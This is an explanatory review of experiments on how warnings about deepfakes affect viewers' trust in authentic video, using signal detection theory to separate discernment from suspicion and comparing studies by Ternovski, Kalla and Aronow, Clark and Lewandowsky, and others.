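# Deepfake warnings and trust in authentic video

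## How can a warning about fakes make people doubt what is real?

A deepfake is a video, image or recording made or altered with machine learning so that a person appears to say or do something they did not. Authentic video is footage that nobody has fabricated or altered to change what it shows. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023), Lewis, Vu and colleagues note that deepfakes have become convincing enough for the FBI and Europol to issue warnings about them. Such warnings are true and well meant, but they can leave people with more false beliefs than before, because viewers on guard against deepfakes may mistake more real footage for fakes. That doubt also helps people caught on authentic footage, who can dismiss it as fake. Legal scholars call this advantage the liar's dividend.

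The effect depends largely on the kind of warning. A general warning is a message that deepfakes exist and can deceive, with no verdict on any particular video. It can be issued without checking any videos, but it doesn't help viewers decide which ones to doubt. John Ternovski, Joshua Kalla and P. M. Aronow found in survey experiments in 2020 that such a warning increased disbelief in video clips whether they were fake or real. A specific warning is a message or label identifying a particular video as a deepfake. Somebody must check the video beforehand, and viewers must trust whoever checks it. In the two experiments of *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, participants watched a deepfake of a witness making an accusation. A warning that the video was fake made them think it less reliable, but the video still influenced how guilty they judged the accused to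 be.

One explanation for this spillover is truth-default theory, set out by the communication researcher Timothy Levine in 2014, which holds that people accept messages as honest until something triggers suspicion. Hameleers and van der Meer (2026), in *Striking the balance between fake and real*, point out that this habit usually serves people well, since by the estimates they cite less than one per cent of the information reaching citizens is false or misleading. A warning about fakes is one trigger for suspicion, and a general warning gives people no way to limit that suspicion to fakes.

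Suspicion also changes how people watch. In *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), researchers tracked viewers' eyes during real and AI-generated clips. Viewers' gaze changed when they were trying to detect fakes. It also varied with whether they judged a clip to be real or fake, even when they were wrong. Whether the clip was actually real had no significant effect. The researchers suggest that viewers search for anomalies that would confirm what they already expect. Real footage that is badly lit or heavily compressed has many such anomalies.

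### Discernment and suspicion

People may reject more deepfakes after a warning because their discernment has improved, meaning that they now believe real videos more than fake ones by a wider margin. Another possible reason is that their suspicion has grown, so they are readier to call any video fake, whether or not it is. Researchers can measure discernment and suspicion separately using signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed to study perception.

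In this theory, each video leaves the viewer with an impression of how fake it looks. Fakes look faker than real videos on average, but the two sets of impressions overlap. The viewer sets a cut-off and calls any video that looks faker than that a fake. Discernment depends on how far apart the two sets are, and suspicion depends on where the viewer puts the cut-off. A viewer who lowers the cut-off will catch more fakes but, because of the overlap, will also call more real videos fake.

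Two observed rates are enough to estimate both quantities. The hit rate, H, is the share of fakes that the viewer calls fake. The false alarm rate, F, is the share of real videos that the viewer calls fake. From these come sensitivity, written d′, which measures discernment, and the criterion, c, which measures the viewer's leaning towards one answer or the other:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

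The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell-shaped normal curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, and 16% gives about −1. Someone who merely guesses calls fakes and real videos fake equally often, so H equals F and d′ is 0. A positive c means that the viewer leans towards answering "real", a negative c that the viewer leans towards "fake". Pure suspicion therefore lowers c and leaves d′ where it was. (Many researchers who study false news count in the other direction, and describe a more suspicious reader as having a higher threshold, or a stricter criterion, for accepting a claim.)

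Two studies show that groups of viewers can be about equally good at telling real videos from fake ones but differ a good deal in how readily they believe what they see. In *Sure Enough to Share?*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) had 973 American adults judge silent clips of everyday scenes, half of them AI-generated, and found a mean sensitivity of 0.66 and a criterion of 0.02, almost exactly neutral. In *Is this real?*, Pehlivanoglu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) used videos of unfamiliar people, some with swapped faces. Their participants recognised 50% of the deepfakes and wrongly called 25% of the real videos fake, which gives a sensitivity of about 0.67 and a criterion of about 0.34, a lean towards judging videos real. The comparison is rough, because the videos differed and the second pair of figures is calculated from group averages.

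Greater caution does not make people more accurate. In *A Signal-Detection Framework for Misinformation Interventions*, Gawronski, Nahon and Ng describe a study in which Americans were good at judging whether political claims were true. When asked instead which claims they would share, participants chose far fewer, but were as likely to share false claims as true ones.

### A worked example

These figures are invented, but the example gives a viewer a sensitivity, or ability to tell fake videos from real ones, close to what researchers have measured. The viewer sees 1,000 videos, 50 of them fake, so the base rate (the share of videos that are fake) is 5%. Before a general warning, the viewer correctly labels 40% of the fakes as fake (the hit rate) and wrongly labels 20% of the real videos as fake (the false alarm rate). After the warning, the hit rate is 60% and the false alarm rate is 37%.

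| Invented example | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes called fake, out of 50 | 20 | 30 |
| Real videos called fake, out of 950 | 190 | about 350 |
| Correct judgements, out of 1,000 | 780 | about 630 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Criterion, c | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Correct judgements if 500 of the 1,000 were fake | 600 | 615 |

After the warning, the viewer catches 10 more fakes but also rejects about 160 more real videos. The viewer's sensitivity, or ability to tell real videos from fake ones, has not changed. Only the criterion has moved, and it is now near zero, which means the viewer no longer leans towards either answer. This viewer does worse than one who leans heavily towards "real" because 95% of the videos are real.

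The harm done by suspicion therefore depends on the base rate, the share of videos that are fake. In this example, the warning raises the hit rate by 20 percentage points and the false alarm rate by 17, so viewers make more correct judgements only if fakes make up more than about 46% of what they see. At a base rate of 1%, the same shift would lead viewers to catch 2 more fakes in every 1,000 videos and to mistake about 168 more real videos for fakes.

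Lewis and colleagues give a formula for a related question, namely how likely a video is to be fake once a viewer has called it fake. With p for the base rate, it is:

Hp / (Hp + F(1 − p))

Before the warning, 20 of the viewer's 210 "fake" verdicts are right, or 9.5%. Afterwards, about 8% are. For a viewer who guesses, the formula reduces to p, the share of videos that are fake, so the verdict adds no information beyond that share.

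A defender of general warnings could object that counting correct judgements treats all mistakes as equally bad. A fabricated video that starts a riot does more damage than a real clip that somebody dismisses. Guay, Berinsky and colleagues (2023) accept in *How to Think About Whether Misinformation Interventions Work* that researchers may weight the two errors differently, provided they state the weights before running the experiment. In the invented case, believing a fake would have to do about sixteen times as much harm as rejecting a real video for the warning to do more good than harm. That is plausible for some videos, but rejecting real footage can also be serious when it shows a crime or a disaster.

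The proportion of fakes in an experiment affects how helpful a warning looks. Researchers often show equal numbers of real and fake items, as Xue and colleagues did with nine of each. This measures sensitivity efficiently, but with an even split the warning in the example looks mildly helpful, raising correct judgements from 600 to 615.

A study that shows participants only fakes is even harder to interpret. Researchers would see the hit rate rise from 40% to 60% but would have no false alarm rate to compare it with. If false alarms had stayed at 20%, sensitivity would have risen to about 1.09, a large gain in discernment. If they had risen to 37%, there would have been no gain at all. Researchers could not tell these two cases apart. Guay and colleagues make the same point about false news, noting that a person may believe few false stories simply because they believe few stories of any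 kind. They warn that an intervention that appears to work when tested only on false items can do more harm than good, since true items are far more common. They recommend showing both kinds and subtracting average belief in the false items from average belief in the true ones.

That subtraction is simpler than d′ and usually moves in the same direction, though the two can differ slightly. In the worked example, the gap between belief in real videos and belief in fakes widens from 20 to 23 percentage points while d′ stays flat. A small improvement on one measure is therefore weak evidence of better judgement, and seeing the results for real and fake items separately helps.

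### Warnings about false news

Researchers found this side effect in text before they looked for it in video. For *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2019) recruited 2,994 people in May 2017 through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Most of them saw nine political headlines laid out as Facebook posts, six false and three true, and rated the accuracy of each from 1 to 4. Some had first read a general warning with advice on spotting false news, modelled on one that Facebook had shown its users the month before. Whether or not they had read the warning, some saw four of the six false headlines tagged as disputed or rated false by the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact.

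On its own, the general warning lowered ratings of false headlines by 0.08 points and ratings of true headlines by 0.12. The difference between these drops was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not establish that the warning reduced belief in true headlines more. Belief fell slightly for both kinds of headline, which is the pattern that general suspicion would produce. The tags worked better than the warning. "Disputed" lowered ratings of the false headlines that carried it by 0.24 points and "Rated false" by 0.34, and neither measurably changed belief in true headlines. Participants rated false headlines as at least somewhat accurate 29% of the time without a tag or warning, and 16% of the time with the "Rated false" tag.

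Two-thirds of the headlines in that experiment were false, so participants had good reason to become more suspicious. The same shift would do more harm in an ordinary news feed. The results also hint at a way to limit the damage. The loss of belief in true headlines disappeared among people who saw both the general warning and the "Rated false" tags. Perhaps the tags directed their suspicion at specific headlines. Clayton and colleagues had not predicted this result, however, and it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

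The researchers offer two possible explanations for the spillover. The warning may bring deception to mind, so that people trust everything on social media less. Or it may produce the "tainted truth" effect known from memory research, in which eyewitnesses who hear that they may have picked up misinformation overcorrect and recognise less of what they really saw. The experiment could not distinguish between these explanations and did not test how long the spillover lasted.

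Later researchers have applied signal detection theory to much larger datasets, mostly on prebunking, and reached conflicting conclusions. Prebunking, or inoculation, means teaching people how a deception works, often with weakened examples, so that they resist it later. *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion* pools individual data from 30 experiments with 30,530 participants. Media literacy training and inoculation did not improve people's ability to tell true from false, but made them readier to judge information false. Paying people for correct answers did improve their ability, without changing how readily they judged information false, which suggests that people have some discernment they do not ordinarily bother to use. Gawronski and colleagues cite an earlier reanalysis of inoculation games that also found more suspicion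 and no gain in discernment.

Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025) found the opposite in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, which covered 33 inoculation experiments with 37,025 participants. Games and videos improved discrimination between reliable and unreliable news, and participants did not become more suspicious of news in general. The disagreement over inoculation remains unresolved. Even if Simchon and colleagues are right, their finding is poor support for a bare general warning, because the games and videos they studied train people to recognise manipulation, whereas a bare warning tells people to be on guard without giving them any practice.

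Hameleers and van der Meer tested whether a milder warning would help in a study of 1,105 Americans. Some participants read a conventional warning about misinformation, while others read a version stressing that most information is honest. The researchers found no direct overall effect on discernment. Some participants lost belief in false statements and some in accurate ones, depending largely on how much they already trusted the media.

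## What did Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow find?

In 2020 American voters heard a lot about deepfakes but saw few of them. Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, counted about 11,700 articles on deepfakes from the country's five most popular news sites, and 62.5% of them used words such as "threat", "danger" or "warn". Earlier experiments had found that political deepfakes persuaded people little, or no more than false text did. The researchers therefore studied whether warnings like those in the press lead people to disbelieve real political video. They had in mind a recent case in which police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of making a deepfake of teenage cheerleaders vaping. Forensic experts found no sign of manipulation, and the arresting officer admitted to having relied on the naked eye.

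Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow ran two online survey experiments in the spring and autumn of 2020, and filed their analysis plans in advance. They recruited participants through Lucid, a company that supplies survey respondents, and screened out inattentive ones. In both experiments, about half the participants saw a general warning about deepfakes directly above a political clip. Under the word "WARNING", the text said that deepfakes increasingly worry computer scientists, and that a computer can now convincingly alter a video so that people appear to say things they never said.

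For the main question, participants rated how far they agreed that the clip was a deepfake, on a seven-point scale from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). The researchers kept this question until late in the survey because asking it might make people suspicious. Before that, they asked a less direct question about whether the politician believed what he was saying.

### The essential-oils experiment

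For Study 1, which had 1,396 participants, an actor played a politician who wanted to make doctors try essential oils on cancer before conventional medicine. The actor also recorded a bland stump speech, which the researchers used to train face-swapping software. The software laid a computer-generated version of the actor's face over his face in the essential-oils clip. The deepfake and the original therefore had the same script and performance, so only visual flaws could distinguish them.

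The researchers randomly assigned each participant to watch one clip, either the original or the deepfake, with or without the warning. This made four groups of about 350 people each.

Among people who watched the deepfake, the warning raised average agreement that the video was fake by 0.5 points, from −0.4 to 0.1. Among those who watched the original, it raised agreement by 0.73 points. Chance alone would produce differences this large less than once in a thousand times (p < 0.001). Cohen's d, which divides a difference by the spread of people's answers, was 0.3 for the deepfake (conventionally a small to medium effect) and 0.5 for the original (a medium effect).

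The warning thus discredited the real clip slightly more than the fake one, the reverse of what its designers would want. Guay and colleagues recommend testing whether an intervention changes discernment by checking the interaction, which here is the difference between the warning's effect on the fake and its effect on the original. That difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.19, not adjusted for dropout). Study 1 therefore gives no evidence that the warning improved discernment and no firm evidence that it harmed it. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a 95% range for the change in discernment from a gain of about 0.1 points to a loss of nearly 0.6, so a large improvement is unlikely, at least for this pair of clips.

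Dropout had to be accounted for because it was uneven. Of the people assigned to the original clip without a warning, 4.9% did not finish the survey, compared with 1.8% in the other three groups combined. Random assignment makes groups alike at the start, but uneven dropout can undo this. As EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Missing Data* explains, the comparison becomes biased if the people who leave would have answered differently from those who stay. For example, if the people who dropped out of the unwarned group were mostly those who thought the clip preposterous and probably fake, those who remained would seem more trusting than the whole group, and the effect of the warning would be overestimated.

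The analysis plan did not specify what to do about this, so the researchers used worst-case bounds, also called Manski bounds after the economist Charles Manski. The method works because no missing answer can lie outside the scale. To find the smallest effect the warning could have had, an analyst assigns +3 to everyone missing from the unwarned group and −3 to everyone missing from the warned group. Swapping those values gives the largest possible effect. The true effect for everyone who started must lie between the two, whatever made people leave.

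These bounds can be too wide to be useful. Coppock's documentation for *attrition*, a software package for such calculations, includes an experiment in which 536 of 1,980 people did not answer a question on a scale from 0 to 6. The bounds run from −1.54 to 1.71, so the effect could be large in either direction. Far fewer people left the essential-oils experiment. The distance between the bounds is the sum of the two groups' dropout rates multiplied by the length of the scale. For the original clip, that is about 0.4 points. If 0.73 is the difference among people who finished, uneven dropout cannot account for all of it, because even the worst case leaves an effect of roughly half a point.

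### The Romney experiment

Participants knew nothing about the fictional politician that the clip could contradict, so they had little reason to expect a deepfake. For Study 2 the researchers wanted a real politician saying something real but surprising, and they chose a clip from a 2002 debate. In it Mitt Romney, a Republican then running for governor of Massachusetts, promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. Jacobson (2012), in the PolitiFact fact-check *Mitt Romney evolved significantly in his position on abortion*, quotes the same promise and documents Romney's reversal. By 2011 Romney opposed abortion in most cases and wanted the Supreme Court to overturn *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had made it legal nationwide, so a viewer in 2020 could reasonably have found the clip suspicious.

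The analysis covered 1,925 people who had correctly identified Romney as a Republican before watching. All of them saw the authentic clip, because the researchers thought it unethical to make a deepfake of Romney. Of these, 959 saw it with the warning and 966 without. Dropout did not differ significantly between the two groups.

People who were warned agreed more strongly that the clip was fake, by 0.26 points (p < 0.001), a small effect (Cohen's d = 0.2). The table also shows the answers of people who watched the deepfake of the actor.

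| Was the clip a deepfake? | Actor, deepfake: no warning | Actor, deepfake: warning | Romney, real: no warning | Romney, real: warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreed | 43.7% | 25.7% | 29.9% | 24.8% |
| Neither | 32.1% | 38.9% | 45.9% | 40.6% |
| Agreed | 24.2% | 35.4% | 24.2% | 34.6% |

The warning made more people undecided about the actor's deepfake and more people convinced it was fake. For Romney, the undecided share fell, so the rise in disbelief cannot be explained by people moving to the middle of the scale.

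The table also shows that the effect was limited. In both columns with a warning, almost two-thirds of viewers still did not call the clip fake. The warning raised the share who did by about ten percentage points. The paper's abstract describes the warning as inducing participants to believe that the videos were fake, which fits that additional tenth of viewers better than the average participant. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) overstates the finding further, citing it as evidence that warnings cause people to assume that all videos are fake.

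The researchers also tested whether the warning affected what people learned about Romney. They argue that voters who reject real footage of a politician's policies may end up uninformed, just as voters who believe a fake may end up misinformed. People who had seen the warning were 14.1 percentage points less likely to answer correctly that Romney had at some point supported women's access to abortion. The researchers also asked participants to name any three facts about Romney. The warning did not change how many people mentioned abortion, but the share who described Romney as supporting abortion rights was 3.1 points lower among those who saw it. Both differences were statistically significant.

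The two figures differ so much partly because the questions were different. The three-facts question could detect a change only among people who thought of abortion unprompted, whereas everyone answered the true-or-false question about it. The true-or-false question also nearly repeated the question of whether the clip was genuine, since the clip may have been the only evidence many participants had. The 14.1-point fall is therefore a better guide to how many people discounted the clip when the subject came up, and the 3.1-point fall to how far the warning changed what they associated with Romney unprompted.

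Both figures compare people who watched the clip with a warning to people who watched it without one. They don't mean that the warning left people knowing less than before they took part. Warned viewers may still have learned something from the clip, though less than the others did.

### Other readings of the result

Ternovski and colleagues conclude that information about deepfakes makes people disbelieve video without helping them to spot fakes. Both experiments provide evidence for the first part of that claim, but only Study 1 does for the second, because Study 2 contained no fake and so could not measure discernment. The share of viewers who called the authentic Romney clip fake (the false alarm rate) rose from 24.2% to 34.6% with the warning. If unwarned viewers would have caught half of a comparable set of fakes, and the warning had raised that share to more than about 62%, discernment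 would have improved despite the extra false alarms.

Study 1 included a deepfake, but even viewers who received no warning could not tell it from the original, so there was little discernment for a warning to improve. The failure to improve detection may therefore be due as much to the quality of this one deepfake as to the warning. Pehlivanoglu and colleagues found that viewers do have some discernment with other material. A warning might help with fakes that contain visible flaws or show a familiar person saying something out of character, but this experiment could not have detected that benefit. The result is still informative about deepfakes that nobody can recognise by eye, which are the kind that worry people most.

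The warned viewers were not obviously unreasonable. The warning was true, and some participants may not have known that such convincing manipulation was possible. Someone who learns that it is, and who cannot tell real clips from fake ones, has a reason to trust any given clip a little less. Half the clips in Study 1 were fake, so an average answer near the middle of the scale was not a bad one. It would be a mistake to apply the same level of doubt to ordinary political footage, because most of it is authentic.

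Viewers may well also have taken the warning as a sign that someone doubted the clip itself, because the word "WARNING" and a description of deepfakes appeared directly above it. The message would then have worked partly as a specific warning, despite its general wording. Ternovski and colleagues compare it to something an American might hear on a news programme, but news programmes do not usually place such a warning over a clip of a politician that the viewer is about to judge. Both experiments put the warning in the same position, so the results cannot separate general distrust from an inference about the clip. Showing the warning on an unrelated page, or a day earlier, would help to separate them.

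Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, found no rise in ratings of fakeness when they showed a general warning before a clip, but each group had only about 40 people.

Some participants may also have guessed what the researchers were looking for and answered accordingly, which psychologists call demand characteristics, because the survey showed them a message about deepfakes and later asked whether they had seen one. The less direct questions offer some reassurance. Across the two experiments, the warning added 6 percentage points to the share of people who said they did not know whether the politician believed what was said in the clip. That question is an imperfect test, since a viewer can accept that footage is real and still doubt that a politician means it. The three-facts question is more persuasive because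 it mentioned neither deepfakes nor abortion, and people's descriptions of Romney's position still changed. This makes it unlikely that participants were only trying to please the researchers. It does not show whether the warning's placement influenced the results, because a viewer who took the warning as a verdict on the clip would sincerely disbelieve it.

### How far the result applies

The researchers acknowledge that they used convenience samples, made up of people who were available online rather than drawn at random from the population. They also note that Romney was an unusual Republican, who had criticised Donald Trump and supported Black Lives Matter, so people might respond differently to footage of another politician. The researchers had planned to examine whether partisans disbelieve things they don't want to hear, but by the time they launched the study, Romney had become too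 divisive among Republicans for them to answer that question with their data.

Participants also watched the clip immediately after the warning appeared. In ordinary life, people may see a politician's video days or weeks after a news item about deepfakes, and the effect could fade in that time. It could also build up, since people may see many such items. The experiments tested one short message, shown once and with no delay, so they did not measure either possibility.

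The researchers made the warning alarmist to imitate press coverage. They caution against concluding that every kind of information about deepfakes will make people disbelieve real political video. They suggest that training people to recognise fakes, or to consider where a video came from, might work better.

They also point out that political deepfakes were fairly uncommon at the time. They cite a 2020 experiment by Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick in which only 4.1% of participants had previously seen a well-known deepfake of Barack Obama that was made as a public warning. Conditions have since changed. During the 2026 midterm campaign, according to The American Prospect (2026), the National Republican Senatorial Committee, a party organisation, made a deepfake of the Democratic candidate James Talarico reading out his own old social media posts, with a small "AI Generated" label in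 one corner. Ternovski and colleagues thought that repeated exposure to deepfakes might weaken the effect they had found. One possible reason is that people learn less from a warning once they know how convincing fakes can be. A new experiment might then find a smaller effect simply because the unwarned group was already suspicious.

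## Do later experiments agree, and can people be warned without this cost?

The closest later test, from April 2023, agrees only in part. In the second of three experiments, Clark and Lewandowsky introduced 275 Americans to John Carter, a fictional local government official. Most watched a one-minute clip in which Carter, apparently filmed in secret in a bar, admits taking a bribe. Some saw an actor's original performance, and others saw a deepfake with a second actor's face swapped in. A control group saw the original with slot-machine noise covering the incriminating words.

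Before the clip, participants read no warning, a general warning or a specific warning. The general warning asked them to "be aware of the existence of deepfake videos" and explained that realistic ones are becoming easier to make. The specific warning told participants the video was a deepfake, which was false for those who then watched the original. After the clip, everyone rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime and whether the video was a deepfake. Both scales ran from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely yes), with "impossible to say" in the middle.

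| Average rating | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real clip: is it a deepfake? | 0.33 | −0.18 | 0.97 |
| Deepfake: is it a deepfake? | 0.27 | 0.18 | 1.88 |
| Real clip: is Carter guilty? | 2.18 | 1.49 | 1.29 |
| Deepfake: is Carter guilty? | 2.14 | 0.73 | 0.62 |

The general warning did not make people more likely to call the real clip fake. Their ratings fell slightly, but not significantly (d = −0.38, 95% confidence interval −0.82 to 0.07). But the warning significantly lowered their belief in Carter's guilt, by 0.69 points (p = 0.011). Most viewers became less certain without changing their minds. The number who judged Carter guilty based on the real video fell only from 35 of 39 to 32 of 39.

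Both results can be true because judging whether a clip is real is different from judging how much it proves. A juror with no particular reason to think a document is forged may still hesitate to convict on it alone after hearing that forgeries are common. Clark and Lewandowsky suggest something similar, borrowing the phrase "generalized uncertainty" from Vaccari and Chadwick. The question about deepfakes may also have put the unwarned group on guard and so hidden a difference between the groups. That can't be the whole explanation, since Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow asked their unwarned participants a similar question and still found a difference.

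Each group had only about 40 people. An experiment of that size would detect an effect as small as the one on the Romney clip (d = 0.2) about one time in seven, and one as large as the effect on the original essential-oils clip (d = 0.5) about six times in ten. A null result was therefore quite likely even if the earlier effects were real. However, the ratings moved in the opposite direction, and the upper end of the confidence interval is below 0.2, so the result is some evidence against the earlier finding.

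The general warning also reduced belief in Carter's guilt about twice as much among people who saw the deepfake (1.41 points) as among those who saw the real clip. This difference would be useful, but it may not be reliable. A rough calculation from the published figures gives it a 95% range of −0.1 to 1.6 points, which includes zero. It is also unclear why people would discount the deepfake more when they barely recognised it as one. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings altogether because they fear adding to cynicism about video, but their results are too uncertain to show whether such warnings do more harm than good.

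### Real clips with a false label

A specific warning can do harm when it is wrong. People who watched the real bribery clip with the false label gave it an average fakeness rating of 0.97, compared with −0.18 among people who read the general warning (p < 0.001, in a comparison planned in advance). The rise was smaller, at 0.64 points, relative to people who read no warning. Even with the false label, 25 of 38 viewers judged Carter guilty because of the video.

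In Experiment 3, run in September 2024, the false label had no detectable effect. Clark and Lewandowsky showed 223 people in the United Kingdom a clip of a fictional vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confessing to her followers that someone had seen her eating meat. Labelling the real clip a deepfake moved its average fakeness rating only from −0.60 to −0.39 (d = 0.12, 95% confidence interval −0.24 to 0.48), and belief in the confession fell from 2.00 to 1.56. Neither change was statistically significant.

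Viewers seem to have checked the label against what they saw. Of the 30 people who correctly judged a labelled deepfake of Palmer to be fake, 24 cited something in the video as their reason, and only 6 mentioned the warning. Checking the video in this way gives authentic footage some protection from a mistaken label. It would help less with a flawless deepfake, where the label may be the only sign that the video is fake.

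### Knowing that one clip is fake

Lewis and colleagues had earlier tested a warning between the general and the specific. They told 365 people in the United Kingdom that at least one of five clips of the actor Tom Cruise was a deepfake, without saying which. The fourth clip was the only fake. Only 21.6% of participants picked that clip alone, while 45% picked more than one clip and so rejected at least one real video. Of those who picked a single clip, 39.3% were right, about twice the rate expected from guessing.

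The task was harder than it looks from the 21.6% figure. Lewis and colleagues calculate that someone who judges each clip correctly 65% of the time would get all five right only 11.6% of the time. The words "at least one" may also have encouraged people to choose several.

The experiment suggests, but does not show, a rise in suspicion, because no unwarned group was asked which clips were fake. Two other groups watched five clips without a warning and then said whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary. About a third of each group said yes, whether the set included the deepfake (32.9%) or not (34.1%).

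In the unwarned groups, people who already knew about deepfakes were 11.6 percentage points more likely to report something odd, after the researchers adjusted for age and other characteristics. They were not significantly better at noticing when a deepfake was present, and in the warned group, people who knew about deepfakes were no better at picking it out. This would fit with years of news about deepfakes having made people more suspicious but no better at spotting fakes. But people who follow such news may differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure.

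### Teaching people what to look for

A warning can also teach people how fakes differ from real material. Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, compared five short lessons on AI-generated images. They recruited 1,200 Americans and analysed the answers of 1,112. One group read tips about common errors, such as extra fingers, inaccurate shadows and incomprehensible text. A second read the same tips with an example image for each, and a third hunted for the errors in a timed game. A fourth did ten rounds of practice with feedback, and a fifth was given a short explanation of how image generators work. Everyone, including a control group with no lesson, then judged 15 images, ten of them fake.

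Tips with examples raised detection of fakes by 13 percentage points, and tips alone by 7.5. The other three lessons made no significant difference. The researchers then ran a second study, with hypotheses registered in advance, and analysed answers from 561 people. The table gives results for the two kinds of tips and the game, with sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) roughly calculated from the group averages.

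| Group | Fakes called fake | Real images called real | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First study: no lesson | 61.3% | 84.0% | 1.28 | 0.35 |
| First study: tips | 68.8% | 83.0% | 1.44 | 0.23 |
| First study: tips with examples | 74.3% | 80.0% | 1.49 | 0.09 |
| First study: game | 65.7% | 81.4% | 1.30 | 0.24 |
| Second study: no lesson | 68.5% | 83.3% | 1.45 | 0.24 |
| Second study: tips | 79.8% | 77.7% | 1.59 | −0.04 |
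| Second study: tips with examples | 81.1% | 83.1% | 1.84 | 0.04 |
| Second study: game | 77.7% | 74.8% | 1.43 | −0.05 |

Tips with examples seem to have improved discernment in both studies, but they also made people somewhat more inclined to answer "fake". In the first study, accuracy on real images fell by 4 points. The drop was not significant, but the confidence interval ran from a gain of 1.3 points to a loss of 9.2. Geissler and colleagues had decided to call a difference negligible only if the whole interval lay within 5 points of zero, so the result is inconclusive by their own test, but in their abstract they describe the lessons as maintaining trust in real images. The second study is more reassuring, since accuracy on real images was almost the same with and without the lesson.

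If only 50 of 1,000 images were fake, people would catch six or seven more fakes with a 13-point gain in accuracy on fakes, but reject 38 more real images with a 4-point loss in accuracy on real ones.

The game in the second study raised detection of fakes by 9 points, but it also lowered accuracy on real images by 8.5 points, the only significant loss in either study. The rough calculation shows no gain in sensitivity, so players had mostly become more suspicious. A test with only fakes would have made the game look successful.

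The benefits may not last. In the first study, the group that had seen tips with examples detected 68.4% of fakes after two weeks, compared with 63.5% in the control group, and the difference was no longer significant. In the second study, that group still detected significantly more fakes than the control group, 77.5% to 68.9%, and was not significantly worse at recognizing real images.

Geissler and colleagues acknowledge two earlier studies in which teaching people to spot fake images made them more likely to misjudge real ones. Guo and colleagues gave people tips about AI-generated images before showing them news headlines with pictures. The tips improved detection of the fakes, but people became worse at recognising real images. Chen and colleagues trained people repeatedly on computer-generated faces, which made them more likely to call any face synthetic. They suspected the cause was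 a lack of real faces in the training. Geissler and colleagues' practice rounds, the only one of their lessons to include real images, offer limited support for that idea. Accuracy on real images did not fall in either of their studies, but people got no better at detecting fakes.

Geissler and colleagues tested only still images, and they caution that the lessons may not apply to video. The tips also depend on visible errors, so advice about extra fingers doesn't help when the hands look right. The researchers still argue that careful inspection will remain useful as image generators improve, partly because propagandists often use cheaper, lower-quality tools.

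Their control group also knew that some of the images would be fake, so the experiment measured the added effect of a lesson on people who were already on guard. It did not measure how much trust in real images people lose when they are first put on guard, which is closer to what Ternovski and colleagues studied.

### Results for video

A Swiss experiment suggests that brief tips help less with well-made deepfake videos. Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta (2025), in *The Short-Term Impact of an On-Site Literacy Intervention on Discerning Deepfake Videos*, tested 1,361 people on ten-second clips. Participants struggled to identify the deepfakes, and a short lesson had no direct effect, although its influence varied with people's media literacy and previous experience of deepfakes. Vogler and Rauchfleisch (2024), in *Deepfakes*, summarise what appears to be the same experiment and add that the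 lesson did not lead people to call real videos fake disproportionately often.

Much of the other research on deepfake warnings can't show whether people lose trust in real video. Clark and Lewandowsky reviewed earlier experiments on warnings and media literacy lessons about deepfake video, and found that only Ternovski and colleagues had included a real video. In one of the other experiments, Hwang, Ryu and Jeong (2021) found that lessons about misinformation in general and lessons about deepfakes both made a deepfake less credible. Participants could have become either better at telling fake video from real or more suspicious of video in general.

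*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, a newer paper, has the same problem because its two experiments, with 1,250 people each, showed only deepfakes. There is still a hint of spillover in the second experiment. The video opened with a voiceover, presented as separate commentary, that described the witness's background. People who had read that the video was a deepfake also rated this commentary as less reliable. They may have doubted it because it was part of the same video, so this is weak evidence about how they would treat a separate, authentic recording.

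### Putting the threat in proportion

Another approach is to tell people about misinformation while telling them how rare it is. Hameleers and van der Meer did this in the milder warning they tested, a guide to recognising trustworthy information. They compared it with a conventional guide to spotting fake news. Each guide had a general version and a version about the war in Ukraine. A control group read about the restoration of a Rembrandt painting. Participants then judged eight true and eight false statements, presented as headlines.

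The more balanced guide did no better than the conventional one. But neither guide significantly affected belief in true statements overall, so the experiment can't show whether balanced wording would help where a warning does reduce that belief. It also did not test deepfakes or video.

Hameleers and van der Meer did find a loss of belief in true statements when they took trust in the media into account, an analysis they had not planned. They estimated that the conventional general warning lowered belief by 1.26 points on a scale from −8 to +8, but only for a hypothetical person whose media trust score is zero. The estimated loss shrinks by 0.30 points for each extra point of trust, to about 0.2 points at the average trust score of 3.62. Among people with high trust, the warning is associated with more belief in true statements. The researchers recommend adapting warnings to how much an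 audience trusts the media, but a new experiment would need to confirm the pattern first.

### Why the results differ

The two sets of video experiments partly agree. Ternovski and colleagues found that warned viewers were more likely to call real clips fake, and Clark and Lewandowsky did not. But both found that real footage influenced viewers less after a general warning. Viewers of the Romney clip were less likely to report his past support for abortion access, and viewers of the bribery clip were less sure that Carter was guilty. Different outcome measures therefore explain some of the apparent conflict, but they don't explain why the results differed when viewers in both sets were asked whether the clip was a deepfake.

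Wording alone probably doesn't explain those answers, because both general warnings began with "WARNING" and said that convincing deepfakes are possible, although Ternovski and colleagues used more alarming language. Placement might matter more, since their warning appeared directly above the clip and Clark and Lewandowsky's came before it. No experiment has varied only the placement.

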